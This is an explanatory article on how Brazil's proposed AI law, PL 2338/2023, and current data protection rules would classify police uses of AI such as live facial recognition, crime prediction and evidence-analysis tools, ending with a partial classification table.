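# How Brazil's proposed AI law classifies police and surveillance uses

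## The bill, where it stands and how it sorts AI by risk

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"), is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence that would cover companies and public bodies, including the police. It would impose heavier duties on systems that could do more harm to people. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has had it since March 2025 and had not voted on it as of 5 December 2026. Brazil still has no general AI law, as Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* (2026) noted in June, so police forces that already search for faces in crowds do so under older rules.

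Police uses of AI are among the hardest to classify under the bill. Police can use the same face-matching software for a search the bill would allow and for one it would forbid, so the product's name does little to show how a use would be classified.

### From a jurists' draft to the Senate vote

The bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022. Congress was already considering several AI bills, including PL 21/2020, a short statement of principles that the Chamber had passed in 2021. The commission, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, had to produce one text to replace them, and it delivered its draft in December 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a bill based on that draft in 2023.

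That first version, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), listed many principles, including the ability to trace a system's decisions to an accountable person or company, due process, the right to contest a decision, and precaution against unintended effects. Civil society groups wanted binding rules to address discrimination. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of Brazilian digital-rights organisations, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that AI reproduces society's existing discrimination, including racism, and that regulation must cover a system's design as well as its results. The argument clearly applies to policing, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

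The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee on AI. Eduardo Gomes, a senator from Tocantins, was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report on a bill and usually a revised text. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's passage, shows that the committee postponed its decision in July 2024 and again on 3 December. In the weeks before the vote, Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-leaning news site, counted almost 200 amendments and blamed the delay on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and on resistance from the right.

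In one late compromise, unrelated to the police, Gomes dropped a provision connected with the "integrity of information". Randolfe Rodrigues, a senator who supported the bill, called the provision confusing and said removing it did not harm the principle. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, had feared for freedom of expression and told Brasil de Fato that he was happy with the result.

The committee approved Gomes's revised text on 5 December 2024. According to the Senate's log, the text incorporated 27 amendments in full and nearly 60 more in part. Senators then filed another 45 for the floor debate, but none was adopted. On 10 December the full Senate adopted the revised text with one drafting change, in Article 44. Four senators voted against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The vote also archived seven other AI bills, including the Chamber's own, PL 21/2020.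 The Senate sent its bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber is now reviewing it.

### The Chamber since March 2025

In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee, which replaces the several permanent committees that would otherwise each examine it. Luísa Canziani chairs the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, is its rapporteur. The Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled public hearings from June to September 2025, followed by the writing of the report, debate and a committee vote. The first hearing was to cover what counts as an AI system and which models of regulation a country can choose from.

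In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and then take the bill to the floor, as PB Agora reported in *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. He told journalists that Ribeiro had not finished his report and that overdue matters were blocking the Chamber's agenda. He also wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The headline of Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* presented agreement with the Senate as a condition of the vote. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, a delay that Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described as a legal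 limbo for companies. The electoral court had its own strict AI requirements in force for the campaign.

Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) profiled him on the campaign trail. On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber handles attached proposals together, and Ribeiro has to take a position on each. Congress also has narrower AI bills that overlap with this one. PL 750/2026 would provide for the use of AI to monitor men who have attacked women, and PL 846/2026 would set rules for the governance of AI in the public sector.

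President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won another term in October, and reports since then disagree on whether the AI bill is a priority for his government. On 12 November the government was concentrating on online betting, a debt-relief programme and the regulation of big technology companies, according to Verenicz (2026), in *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*. A week later Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) listed the AI bill among the priorities for the end of the year. By 25 November the bill was no longer listed. Alves (2026), in *Desenrola, big techs e bets*, gave the priorities as Verenicz's three plus the 2027 budget, and reported that the government wanted the main votes done by 17 December.

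The Chamber has little time to vote on the AI bill before its recess begins on 23 December, so a vote by then is possible but would be a surprise. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess. Jornal de Brasília (2026), in *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara*, expected this to unblock votes on the budget and the big-tech bill, which is separate from the AI bill. The same day, the Chamber gave urgent status to 16 bills, which lets them skip the committees. One of them sets rules for giving platform users' data to the police without a prior court order, as Grandi (2026) reports in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*.

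### The steps that remain

Before the bill can become law, the special committee has to vote on Ribeiro's report, unless the Chamber takes the bill straight to the floor. The whole Chamber then votes. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, which the Senate cited when it sent the bill over, the Chamber acts as the reviewing house. If it approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president. If it rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate.

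The last of these is by far the most likely. One speaker in an early debate on the bill, transcribed by Senado Federal, assumed that a text this complex would come back with changes. If it does, the Senate can only accept or reject the Chamber's amendments, and its own wording stands wherever it rejects them. This gives Motta a practical reason to agree on amendments with the senators beforehand.

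The president then has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law without his signature. Deputies and senators can override a veto in a joint session by an absolute majority of each house.

The present legislature ends before much of this can happen, and new deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027. At the end of each legislature the Chamber shelves many of its unfinished proposals, but Article 105 of its standing rules has long exempted bills that came from the Senate, so the AI bill should carry over. The special committee should end with the legislature, as temporary committees do. The Chamber's next president would then have to set up a new committee and name a rapporteur, or bring the bill to the floor without a committee. A new rapporteur could start from a different draft.

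The incoming Congress will also be further to the right, according to Verenicz's headline. *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026), from the law and politics news service JOTA, forecasts that AI regulation will return to the government's agenda in Lula's next term and lists passing an AI law among the challenges.

The analysis below uses the Senate text of 10 December 2024, the only version either house has approved. The Senate can return to this text if it rejects the Chamber's changes, but Ribeiro's report could still alter any article in it. Commentary from 2023 deals with the bill as Pacheco introduced it, before Gomes rewrote it, so it may not apply to the Senate text.

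### Regulation by risk

The Senate text sets rules for each use of AI according to how much harm it could do, an approach close to that of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Brasil de Fato summarised the test as the effect of each tool on human life and fundamental rights. A legislature can also write rules for each sector, such as banking or medicine, or set principles for everyone and leave the courts to apply them, which is roughly what PL 21/2020 did.

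The bill prohibits AI systems in its top class, excessive risk. One example would be a government score that ranks citizens by their social behaviour and determines who gets a public service. Tersandro Vilela, in an article on the Senate vote, also cites systems that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that make criminal predictions. How far the ban on prediction reaches depends on its exact wording, which matters a great deal for the police.

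Below that comes high risk. These uses stay legal but carry extra duties, because a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty. An employer may use software that ranks job applicants, for example, but the people who build and run it have to work out in advance whom it could harm and what they will do about it. The bill calls this an algorithmic impact assessment. Brasil de Fato also listed measures against discriminatory bias among the duties in the late-2024 draft.

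Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into neither class and is exempt from these special duties. Some Brazilian press accounts count the levels differently. Vilela, for example, describes four: excessive, high, medium and low. The bill imposes a ban or heavy duties only on the top two, and nearly all the argument over police systems is about the line between them.

The scheme's advantage is that a small firm with a harmless product does not have to do as much paperwork as a police force. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which class each system belongs in. The developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it, makes the first decision in what the bill calls a preliminary assessment, and both can benefit from a lower class. A system can also change class when its owner finds a new use for it. For example, a city might buy a camera network to count pedestrians,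 and the police might later connect it to a list of wanted people.

The bill also aims to promote AI. SEESP's *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023*, a briefing from the engineers' union of São Paulo state, lists among the bill's aims public policies to encourage the use of AI in health, education, infrastructure and public security. The same law could therefore encourage some police uses of AI and prohibit others.

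### Finding a face in a crowd

The sharpest disputes concern remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone from a distance by comparing a physical trait, usually the face, with those of many people in a database. The person may never know that it happened. Unlocking a phone is different because the software compares one face with one stored face, and the owner has chosen to take part.

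In a typical system, software finds a face in a camera image, converts it into a string of numbers, and compares those numbers with the ones stored for each person on a watchlist, a database of wanted or missing people. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system sends an alert when a score passes a threshold set by the operator. Because the alert only indicates a resemblance, an officer still has to establish who the person is.

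Police can identify people from camera images either live or after the fact. A live system checks people as they walk past a camera, for example at a station gate, and officers can stop someone within minutes. After-the-fact identification uses recorded images, as when a detective takes a still from a shop's camera the day after a robbery and searches a database for the face. Both may use the same software, but the live search checks everyone who passes, while the later search starts from a particular person the police already have reason to look for. The Senate text prohibits live identification in public places, with exceptions that its critics consider far too wide.

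The LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018, is Brazil's general data protection law. It sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may use personal data, and it treats biometric data as sensitive, but it largely excludes data that the state processes for public security. The ANPD, the national data protection authority, supervises compliance with the LGPD, and the Senate text would also have it coordinate AI supervision.

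## The data protection rules that bind the police today

Until Congress passes an AI law, the LGPD is the starting point for judging a police system. Under the LGPD, a company that scans faces needs a legal ground from a fixed list, which is shorter for sensitive data such as biometrics. The company must also follow ten principles, which include having a specific purpose, using no more data than the purpose needs, keeping data accurate and not discriminating. The ANPD can fine companies that break these rules. Article 4 exempts most police work from them but restores some conditions in four short paragraphs.

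### Article 4, clause by clause

The *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018, as amended) does not apply to personal data processed exclusively for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and repression of crimes (Article 4, item III).

The ANPD relied on the word "exclusively" in Article 4 when it examined how 30 football clubs collect their fans' faces. Clubs scan faces to check that the person at the turnstile bought the ticket, and some also share the data with the police, who look for people with outstanding arrest warrants. The ANPD (2025) concluded that the clubs' own scanning falls entirely under the LGPD, because it arises from a sale to a consumer. Only what happens after the data reach the police can fall under the lighter regime of Article 4. The same reasoning should apply to a city that uses one camera network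 both to manage traffic and to find wanted people, so the traffic use would stay under the full law.

Paragraph 1 leaves police data to a separate law. That law must contain measures that are proportionate and strictly necessary to serve the public interest. It must also respect due process, the general principles of data protection and the rights that the LGPD gives individuals. Paragraph 1 sets no interim rule until Congress passes that law.

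Paragraphs 2 and 4 limit how private companies may process police data. A company may do so only in a procedure under the authority of a public body, and the ANPD must receive specific notice of it. Even then, a private-law entity may process an entire police database only if the state owns all of the entity's capital. A vendor can maintain face-matching software under a police contract. On a plain reading, though, a force that gave the vendor its entire watchlist database to host would break the law, whatever safeguards the contract contained.

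Under paragraph 3, the ANPD issues technical opinions or recommendations on the excluded uses and must request data protection impact reports, the LGPD's own assessment document, from those responsible. The paragraph sets no penalty for a police force that ignores the request, and it does not require a force to write a report before anyone asks for one.

### Paraná's police databases

A dispute in the southern state of Paraná shows how these limits work. The state government wants to sell Celepar, its technology company, which holds the public security secretariat's databases. Two left-wing parties, PT and PSOL, went to the Supreme Court to challenge the state law authorising the sale. According to NeoFeed, they argue that only the federal government may legislate on data protection and that the law violates the right to privacy. In February 2026 Justice Flávio Dino suspended part of the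 law. He cited the state's audit court, which had found that Paraná lacked even minimal studies of the risks of giving up control, according to Correio Braziliense's *Flávio Dino suspende privatização da Celepar* (2026).

In a technical note of April 2026, the ANPD concluded that Celepar already failed to comply with paragraph 4, regardless of the sale, because it held all the secretariat's data without being wholly public (ANPD, 2026). Celepar is a private-law company with mixed capital, and its listed shareholders include the state, the electricity company Copel and Celepar's own foundation.

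The ANPD responded by asking Paraná for a map of the databases, showing whether the police data was in separate databases or only in separate sections of the same one. It also asked for each shareholder's percentage and a plan, with deadlines, for complying with paragraph 4 if the sale fell through. Paraná had already sent two impact reports in March, along with a project to isolate much of the police data. The ANPD imposed no penalty and postponed a definitive opinion on the sale because court rulings kept changing the situation.

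The Supreme Court case is still open. In November, Justice Alexandre de Moraes saw unresolved risks to the data, while Justice Cristiano Zanin thought the court should not hear the case (Queiroz, 2026, *Moraes vê riscos na venda da Celepar*). Justice Dias Toffoli then interrupted the judgment, according to a 26 November report (Moreira, 2026, *Toffoli interrompe julgamento que envolve privatização da Celepar*). If Zanin's view prevails, the court will not decide what guarantees the Constitution requires when a state sells the company that holds its police data.

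### The law that Congress has not passed

The Chamber had a commission of jurists draft the separate law that paragraph 1 calls for. The *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020), which lawyers often call the "criminal LGPD", would cover data that the authorities process for public security and criminal prosecution, but not for national defence or state security. Its general rules would bind the federal government, the municipalities and the states, whose forces do most of the policing. It would require an impact report before the police could use high-risk surveillance technology. It would also prohibit continuous real-time identification of people in general, unless this was connected to a particular criminal case and a judge had authorised it. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, would supervise compliance.

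In 2022 Coronel Armando, then a deputy, introduced PL 1515/2022, a bill on the same subject that also covers national defence and state security. Congress has enacted neither text. In December 2025 a coalition of civil society groups said the specific law was still missing, in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). In April 2026 the ANPD still had only Article 4 to apply to Paraná's police databases. PL 1515/2022 began in the Chamber, so it lacks the exemption that should carry the AI bill into the next legislature, and the Chamber could shelve it early in 2027.

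Congress has moved faster on a narrower change that loosens the rules. On 17 March 2026 the Chamber passed PL 3630/2025, which would let shops publish images of people they catch committing crimes on their premises, and sent it to the Senate. The shop would have to report the crime to the police and avoid exposing bystanders. In *Indicação 025/2026*, Fragoso (2026), head of the criminal law committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, objected that a shopkeeper would be deciding whether a crime had occurred before any court did. The bill would amend the LGPD's general rules and leave Article 4 unchanged.

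### Two readings of the exclusion

The reading most favourable to the police relies on the opening words of Article 4, under which the LGPD "does not apply". On this view, the conditions in paragraph 1 are instructions to Congress about a future law, and until that law exists the police need only their ordinary legal powers. Police practice has largely followed this reading. Transparência Brasil and its partners report that police began using facial recognition in 2014 and that its use has grown without any regulatory framework.

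The ANPD takes a narrower view of the exclusion in Technical Note 175/2023, which it issued after a unit of the Justice Ministry brought it the Safe Stadium project. In that project, the ministry uses facial recognition to find, for example, ticket buyers with outstanding warrants. The ANPD concluded that Article 4 lets it give opinions on police data but limits those opinions to service of the public interest, due process, the general principles of data protection and the rights of individuals. It then made 23 recommendations. According to Mayer Brown's *Key Takeaways from ANPD's Technical Note 175/2023/CGF* (2023), the ANPD said that an impact report should consider how the LGPD's principles affect each processing activity.

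In a follow-up note in 2024, the ANPD told the ministry that it needed a formal legal act authorising clubs to share fans' data with the police, because the General Sports Law of 2023 sets no criteria or limits for sharing. It also asked the ministry to collect only the data the project strictly needed, limit how long it kept them, and write clearer transparency clauses into its agreements with clubs.

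Transparência Brasil and its partners agree with the ANPD that the principles and rights still apply, but they also argue that scanning the whole population exceeds what criminal prosecution requires and that these systems are illegitimate without the missing law. The ANPD recommended improvements to Safe Stadium but did not call for ending it.

Paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 of Article 4 are in force and deal only with the excluded data, so the police are not wholly exempt from the LGPD. The police have a stronger argument about the principles, because paragraph 1 lists them as contents of the future law and nothing in Article 4 applies them directly in the meantime.

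The Constitution fills much of this gap. In 2020, when the Constitution did not yet contain an express right to data protection, the Supreme Court derived one from it and suspended a measure that would have made telephone companies hand customers' details to the national statistics agency. In February 2022, Constitutional Amendment 115 added the right to Article 5, as item LXXIX. The right is guaranteed "under the terms of the law", which leaves Congress room to set the details, but as a fundamental right it binds the police whether or not Congress has done so.

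The Supreme Court's rulings on data sharing come closest to settling the point. In 2021, in a case about the federal intelligence agency, the court held that other public bodies may pass data to the agency only when they show a public interest and follow a formal procedure. In 2022 it considered a decree on data sharing across the federal government. Justice Gilmar Mendes, in STF's *ADI 6649 / DF* (2022), treated the case as a question of what limits and safeguards the Constitution places on such sharing. The court required a specific purpose and the minimum necessary data. For intelligence work it set four conditions:

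- The measures must be proportionate and strictly necessary.
- The body must open a formal procedure and give its reasons in advance, so that a judge can review them.
- It must use secure systems that record who had access.
- It must respect the LGPD's general principles and individual rights as far as they are compatible with the work.

The fourth condition seriously weakens the police reading. Article 4 excludes intelligence for state security, yet the court applied the LGPD's principles to it. The ruling concerned a federal decree and did not deal with street cameras, so it can be extended to a state police force only by analogy. The analogy is good because scanning a crowd affects far more people who have nothing to do with any investigation. The ANPD's position therefore seems the most defensible, namely that the LGPD's principles apply to police work but its fines and detailed procedures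 do not.

A person whom the police stop after a false match will probably have to go to court to seek redress. The Constitution makes the state liable for damage its agents cause, and Transparência Brasil and its partners argue that this includes wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error.

Ferreira (2025) surveyed and interviewed civil and military police officers in the Federal District, receiving 278 questionnaire responses. Most officers thought facial recognition was effective for finding suspects, but few used it. They named unclear rules, poor training and weak legal backing as the main obstacles.

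Weak limits have also allowed improper access to a system reserved for security forces. A Justice Ministry audit cited by Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, found that Rio de Janeiro's state government had used the taxpayer numbers of about 70 million people, almost a third of Brazil's population, to get in. Data Privacy Brasil wants the ANPD's planned rules on data sharing between public bodies to cover public security specifically.

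### The ANPD's consultation on biometric data

The ANPD has begun work on rules for biometric data in general. It took written comments from 2 June to 1 August 2025 on 18 questions, some of them about facial recognition, and received 88 submissions. About 78 per cent came from people answering on behalf of an organisation that processes data. The submissions therefore lean towards users of the technology and include little from people who have been scanned without knowing it.

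The ANPD (2025) summarised the answers in a technical note. Most respondents agreed that a photograph is not biometric data until software extracts identifying features from it. On this view, a folder of police mugshots would legally become biometric data when a force loads it into a face-matching system.

Some respondents wanted controllers to publish error rates, including false positives, and the risks of bias against vulnerable groups. Others wanted only general descriptions in public security and fraud prevention, arguing that details of algorithms or databases could compromise investigations. That objection is reasonable for the contents of a watchlist but much weaker for error rates, since knowing how often a system is wrong does little to help a fugitive avoid a camera.

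The consultation recorded agreements and disagreements but produced no binding rule. Under the ANPD's procedures, a call for comments does not represent its final position. A later regulation would set a useful standard for companies and for the systems cities run outside policing, but Article 4 would still limit its direct effect on the police.

### The Justice Ministry's 2025 ordinance

The most detailed rules on police AI now in force come from the executive branch. Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria MJSP nº 961* (2025), an ordinance of 24 June 2025, covers information technology in criminal investigation and security intelligence. It binds seven federal bodies, including the Federal Police, the Federal Highway Police and the National Public Security Force. State and municipal forces must follow it only in projects that buy technology with money from the National Public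 Security Fund or the National Penitentiary Fund, so it does not apply to cameras a city buys with its own money.

Article 11 prohibits the use of AI for live remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with five exceptions:

- A criminal investigation or prosecution, if a judge has given reasoned authorisation in advance, there are reasonable signs that someone took part in an offence, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one.
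- A search for crime victims or missing people, or a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
- A crime in progress with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years, if the police inform a judge immediately.
- The recapture of escaped defendants or prisoners.
- The execution of arrest warrants, and of court orders that ban someone from certain places.

The last exception covers finding people with outstanding warrants, the most common reason for checking street camera footage against a watchlist. Police need no further authorisation from a judge to use it. The ordinance doesn't limit the length of a deployment or the number of cameras or names, and it sets no accuracy threshold. A separate article prohibits indiscriminate use without a definite or declared aim, but a force could answer that executing warrants is its declared aim. A permanent system that scans everyone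 could therefore comply with the ordinance.

For AI uses outside the five exceptions, a force must write a formal justification and first study the possible harms. This rule most naturally covers other uses of AI, such as after-the-fact identification. But the wording is loose enough that a force could argue it may also justify live identification in a sixth situation, which would defeat the ban.

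Officers using an AI system must also review any result that could harm fundamental rights. Forces must control access, carry out periodic audits and log each access with the user's name, taxpayer number, IP address, date and time. They should also record searches when technically possible. These logs could expose the kind of misuse that the audit in Rio found.

Criminal law scholars, including França Júnior, describe the ordinance as a clear attempt at institutional control in a field with little regulation or transparency. It is progress for the federal forces, but it is a ministerial act, so a later minister can change or revoke it without a vote in Congress.

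A second ordinance affects how detectives may show a witness the picture of a suspect they found with face-matching software. Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Portaria do Ministro nº 1122/2026* (2026) prohibits showing that picture alone and requires at least four pictures of similar-looking people alongside it, which AI may generate. The rules bind the Federal Police and the National Force. The states' civil police, who investigate most crimes, may choose whether to adopt them, and full adoption gives them priority for some federal funds. The ordinance does not regulate the cameras or the matching software.

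### What a police force must and need not do

The duties depend on which force runs the system and who pays for it, and a state or city may add its own. Every police force must:

- keep any private contractor under a public body's authority, make sure the ANPD receives notice of the arrangement, and never let a company that is not wholly state-owned process a whole police database;
- expect the ANPD to request a data protection impact report;
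- use the data for a specific purpose, take no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and avoid discrimination, on the reading that the Supreme Court's rulings support.

A federal force, or a state or municipal force that buys the technology with money from the two federal funds, must also:

- keep live facial recognition in public places within the five exceptions;
- have officers review AI results that could harm people's rights;
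- log access, carry out audits and justify other uses of AI in writing.

Under these rules, no police force needs to:

- ask people for consent before scanning their faces;
- obtain the ANPD's approval before it switches a system on;
- publish an impact report or the system's error rates;
- treat the ANPD's recommendations as orders backed by fines.

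## How to classify a police system under the bill

Under the AI bill, unlike the rules now in force, a police force's duties would depend on how it uses a system. The force would first check whether the bill covers the system, then whether Article 13 prohibits the use, and then whether Article 14 lists it as high risk. The Senate attached the final wording to the bill's file on 19 December 2024 (National Congress, 2024). Its article numbers differ from those of the 2023 bill, so older commentary often cites numbers that no longer apply.

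### Scope and exclusions

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to generate results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Face-matching software meets this definition, but a database query that returns every record with a given surname does not, because the software only looks up the name someone typed.

Article 1 excludes four kinds of system, and police systems are not among them. For the police this reverses the position under the LGPD. The four exclusions cover:

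- private, non-economic use by individuals;
- services that only store or carry data for AI systems;
- systems "developed and used solely and exclusively" for national defence;
- research, testing and development before a system goes into service.

The bill excludes AI systems that are both developed and used solely for national defence. An army drone that tracks vehicles near a border would be outside the bill. If a state police force borrowed the same tracking software for a football match, the bill would apply. The name of Brazil's "military police" does not bring them under the exclusion, since they are the states' uniformed police and patrol the streets. The classification is harder when the federal government sends soldiers to keep order in a city. The Constitution lists defending the country and maintaining law and order as separate tasks of the armed forces, so the better reading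 is that the bill covers AI systems used in such operations.

Intelligence work is also within scope, because the bill excludes defence but not state security, whereas the LGPD excludes both. The defence exclusion also means that Article 13's ban on autonomous weapons would not cover weapons built and used only for defence, even though armed forces are the most likely users of such weapons. In practice, the ban would apply mainly to the police and private companies.

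The research exclusion covers research on AI systems before they reach the market. Police could misread it because its Portuguese text begins with *investigação*, a word that also means a criminal investigation. Tests under real conditions must still comply with the bill, so a police force that tried out facial recognition on a carnival crowd could not avoid the rules by calling it a pilot.

### The preliminary assessment

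Once a force knows that the bill applies, it can carry out its preliminary assessment. Article 12 contains no questionnaire for this. It refers to the criteria in the bill's chapter on risk and to the state of the art. A force would therefore have to derive its own questions from the bans and the high-risk list, and a useful record would cover:

- what the system produces, such as an identity, a score or a summary;
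- whether the result concerns an individual, a group or a place;
- what officers do with the result, and whether it influences a decision;
- whether the system identifies people live in a public place;
- which other uses the same software allows.

The force may also ask the developer for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets.

The Senate text makes the assessment optional, saying only that an organisation "may" assess its system. One that does earns benefits under the article on penalties and can receive priority in conformity assessments. The 2023 bill required the provider of every system to carry out an assessment and to keep a record if the system was not high risk. It also set penalties for fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessments. Gomes explained in *Complementação de Voto*, his report of 3 December 2024, that he had relaxed the rules out of respect for economic freedom.

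That reason hardly applies to the police, who do not run a business. CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet policy in Brazil, also sees a contradiction in a law that regulates by risk but lets the regulated body skip assessing it. In a technical note of March 2026, it recommended a mandatory assessment, which could be as simple as comparing the system with the two lists. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing by Coalizão Direitos na Rede for the Chamber's special committee, contains the same demand, with simpler rules for small companies.

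Other articles partly fill the gap. A sectoral authority, a federal body that regulates a particular field, may ask for an assessment. The competent authority may reclassify a system after giving notice and hearing the organisation's defence, and may order an algorithmic impact assessment. Article 23 also requires public bodies to publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems. Because a police force cannot publish an assessment it never made, Article 23 arguably makes the assessment compulsory for high-risk public systems. But a force that skips the assessment may never recognise its system as high risk.

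A system needs a new assessment when its use changes. Under Article 18, a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the legal role of developer. Several senators wanted to exempt deployers that changed only the purpose, but Gomes refused because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. A city that connected its pedestrian-counting cameras to a watchlist would therefore have a developer's duties as well as a deployer's.

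### The ban on predicting who will commit crimes

Article 13 prohibits the development, implementation and use of the systems it lists. Its ban on live identification has exceptions for the police. It also bans crime prediction, with no exceptions for the police. This ban covers systems whose purpose is to assess the personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour of individuals or groups to estimate the risk of crimes, infractions or reoffending.

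Almost every element of that definition is broad. The past behaviour can be "criminal or not", so a score based on a person's travel or friendships is covered as well as one based on convictions. The ban covers groups, so a force could not avoid it by scoring the members of a football supporters' club collectively. It also covers "infractions", which in Brazilian law include administrative offences as well as crimes. The provision does not require the score to be the only basis for a decision, so a judge who read a reoffending score alongside a social worker's report would still be using a prohibited system.

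The ban also applies to private bodies. Read literally, it would prohibit an insurer from scoring customers by how likely they are to commit fraud. A tool that checks whether a particular claim is fraudulent is different because it examines something that has already happened.

Police can put a general-purpose AI system to a prohibited use even if its developer did not build a prohibited system. For example, a detective could ask a chatbot built for other purposes to estimate whether a suspect will offend again. Article 13 also requires developers to take measures against such uses, but does not specify which.

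Another ban, in Article 13, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities to induce behaviour harmful to their fundamental rights. A system that exploited a detainee's mental illness to obtain a confession would plausibly fall under it, since the Constitution protects the right to remain silent.

### The high-risk entries for police work

If no ban applies, the force turns to Article 14. Several of its entries concern the police directly:

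- **Crime analysis (IX).** Police search large datasets, from different sources or in different formats, to identify behavioural patterns and profiles. The crimes must involve natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies.
- **Evidence and profiling (X).** Administrative authorities assess the credibility of evidence during an investigation or prosecution, or predict offences from profiles of individuals.
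- **Emotion recognition (XI).** Biometric systems recognise emotions. The entry leaves out systems that only confirm a specific person's identity.
- **Migration control (XII).** Authorities assess whether a person or group may enter the country, a job that Brazil gives to the Federal Police.

Two more entries can be relevant. The first covers systems that sort calls or set priorities for essential public services, such as fire and medical services, and could extend to software that ranks calls to the police emergency line. The second covers tools that help judges investigate facts and apply the law, where individual freedoms are at risk.

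The entry on evidence has two drafting problems. It refers to "administrative authorities", while the entry on crime analysis refers to "police authorities", so a police force might argue that the evidence entry covers only bodies such as tax inspectors. That argument is weak because a Brazilian police inquiry is an administrative procedure. The evidence entry also joins weighing evidence to predicting offences with only a comma, so someone could read it as covering only tools that weigh evidence in order to predict offences. That would make little sense, and it is more natural to read them as two separate uses.

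The migration entry is narrower than the one in the 2023 bill, which covered all migration management and border control. Under the Senate text, software that assesses travellers at an airport is high risk, but software that ranks residence applications from people already in Brazil does not clearly qualify.

A listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class. Article 14 exempts systems that serve as intermediate technology and do not influence or determine the result or decision. It also exempts systems that perform a restricted procedural task, such as converting an audio file into another format. The first exemption requires that the system not influence the decision at all, so an analysis tool does not qualify merely because a detective always makes the final decision. A tool that determines which of 40,000 messages a detective reads first influences the decision, even if the detective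 eventually reads them all.

### Where the ban and the high-risk list meet

The ban in Article 13 and the evidence entry in Article 14 both deal with predicting crime. A profile consists of a person's characteristics and past behaviour, so a tool that predicts reoffending from a profile seems to be both prohibited under Article 13 and permitted with duties under Article 14.

The overlap comes from the Senate's rewrite of the bill. The 2023 version, which the Senado Federal published, listed individual crime-risk assessments and predictions based on profiles as separate high-risk entries, so the repetition was harmless. Gomes's text turned the entry on individual assessments into a ban, in nearly the same words, and left the profile entry on the high-risk list.

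If a system fits both the ban on prediction and the profile entry, a court should apply the ban. Article 13 lists each exception to the ban on live identification but provides none for prediction, and Article 14 only classifies uses and does not authorise any. A police lawyer could still argue that the profile entry creates an exception for official investigations because it is the more specific rule. Courts also presume that a statute contains no useless words, and a strict ban would leave little for the profile entry to cover.

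On that reading, the profile entry still covers a few tools. One is software that compares profiles of known burglars with a burglary, since it estimates who committed a past crime. Another is software that predicts who will become a victim. The 2023 bill expressly listed risk assessments of potential victims as high risk, but the Senate text does not mention them in either class.

In domestic violence cases, it can be hard to separate assessing the victim from assessing the offender. Law 14.149 of 2021 created a national form for assessing the risk to women who report violence, and it includes questions about the aggressor's earlier conduct. Software that turned the answers into a score would estimate a woman's danger from the aggressor's past behaviour. Read literally, Article 13 would prohibit such software, even though its purpose is to decide who needs protection. The Chamber could solve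 this by explicitly listing victim assessments as high-risk and deleting the words on profile-based prediction.

### Eight systems classified

The table applies the Senate text to eight common types of system, on the reading that the ban takes precedence over the high-risk list.

| System | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending score | Prohibited | It assesses a person's past conduct or traits to estimate the risk of a new offence. A human final decision makes no difference. |
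| Map of likely crime locations | Probably high risk | It ranks places, so the ban does not apply if it uses only reports of past crimes. It searches crime data for behavioural patterns. Adding data on who lives in each area could make it a prohibited assessment of a group. |
| Tool that searches seized phones | High risk if it finds patterns or builds profiles | It combines messages, photos and locations to reconstruct a person's habits and contacts. A plain keyword search probably falls into neither class. |
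| Tool that rates the reliability of evidence | High risk | The entry on the credibility of evidence covers it directly. |
| Emotion detection in interviews | High risk | The emotion recognition entry covers it. Using the result to predict reoffending would make it prohibited. |
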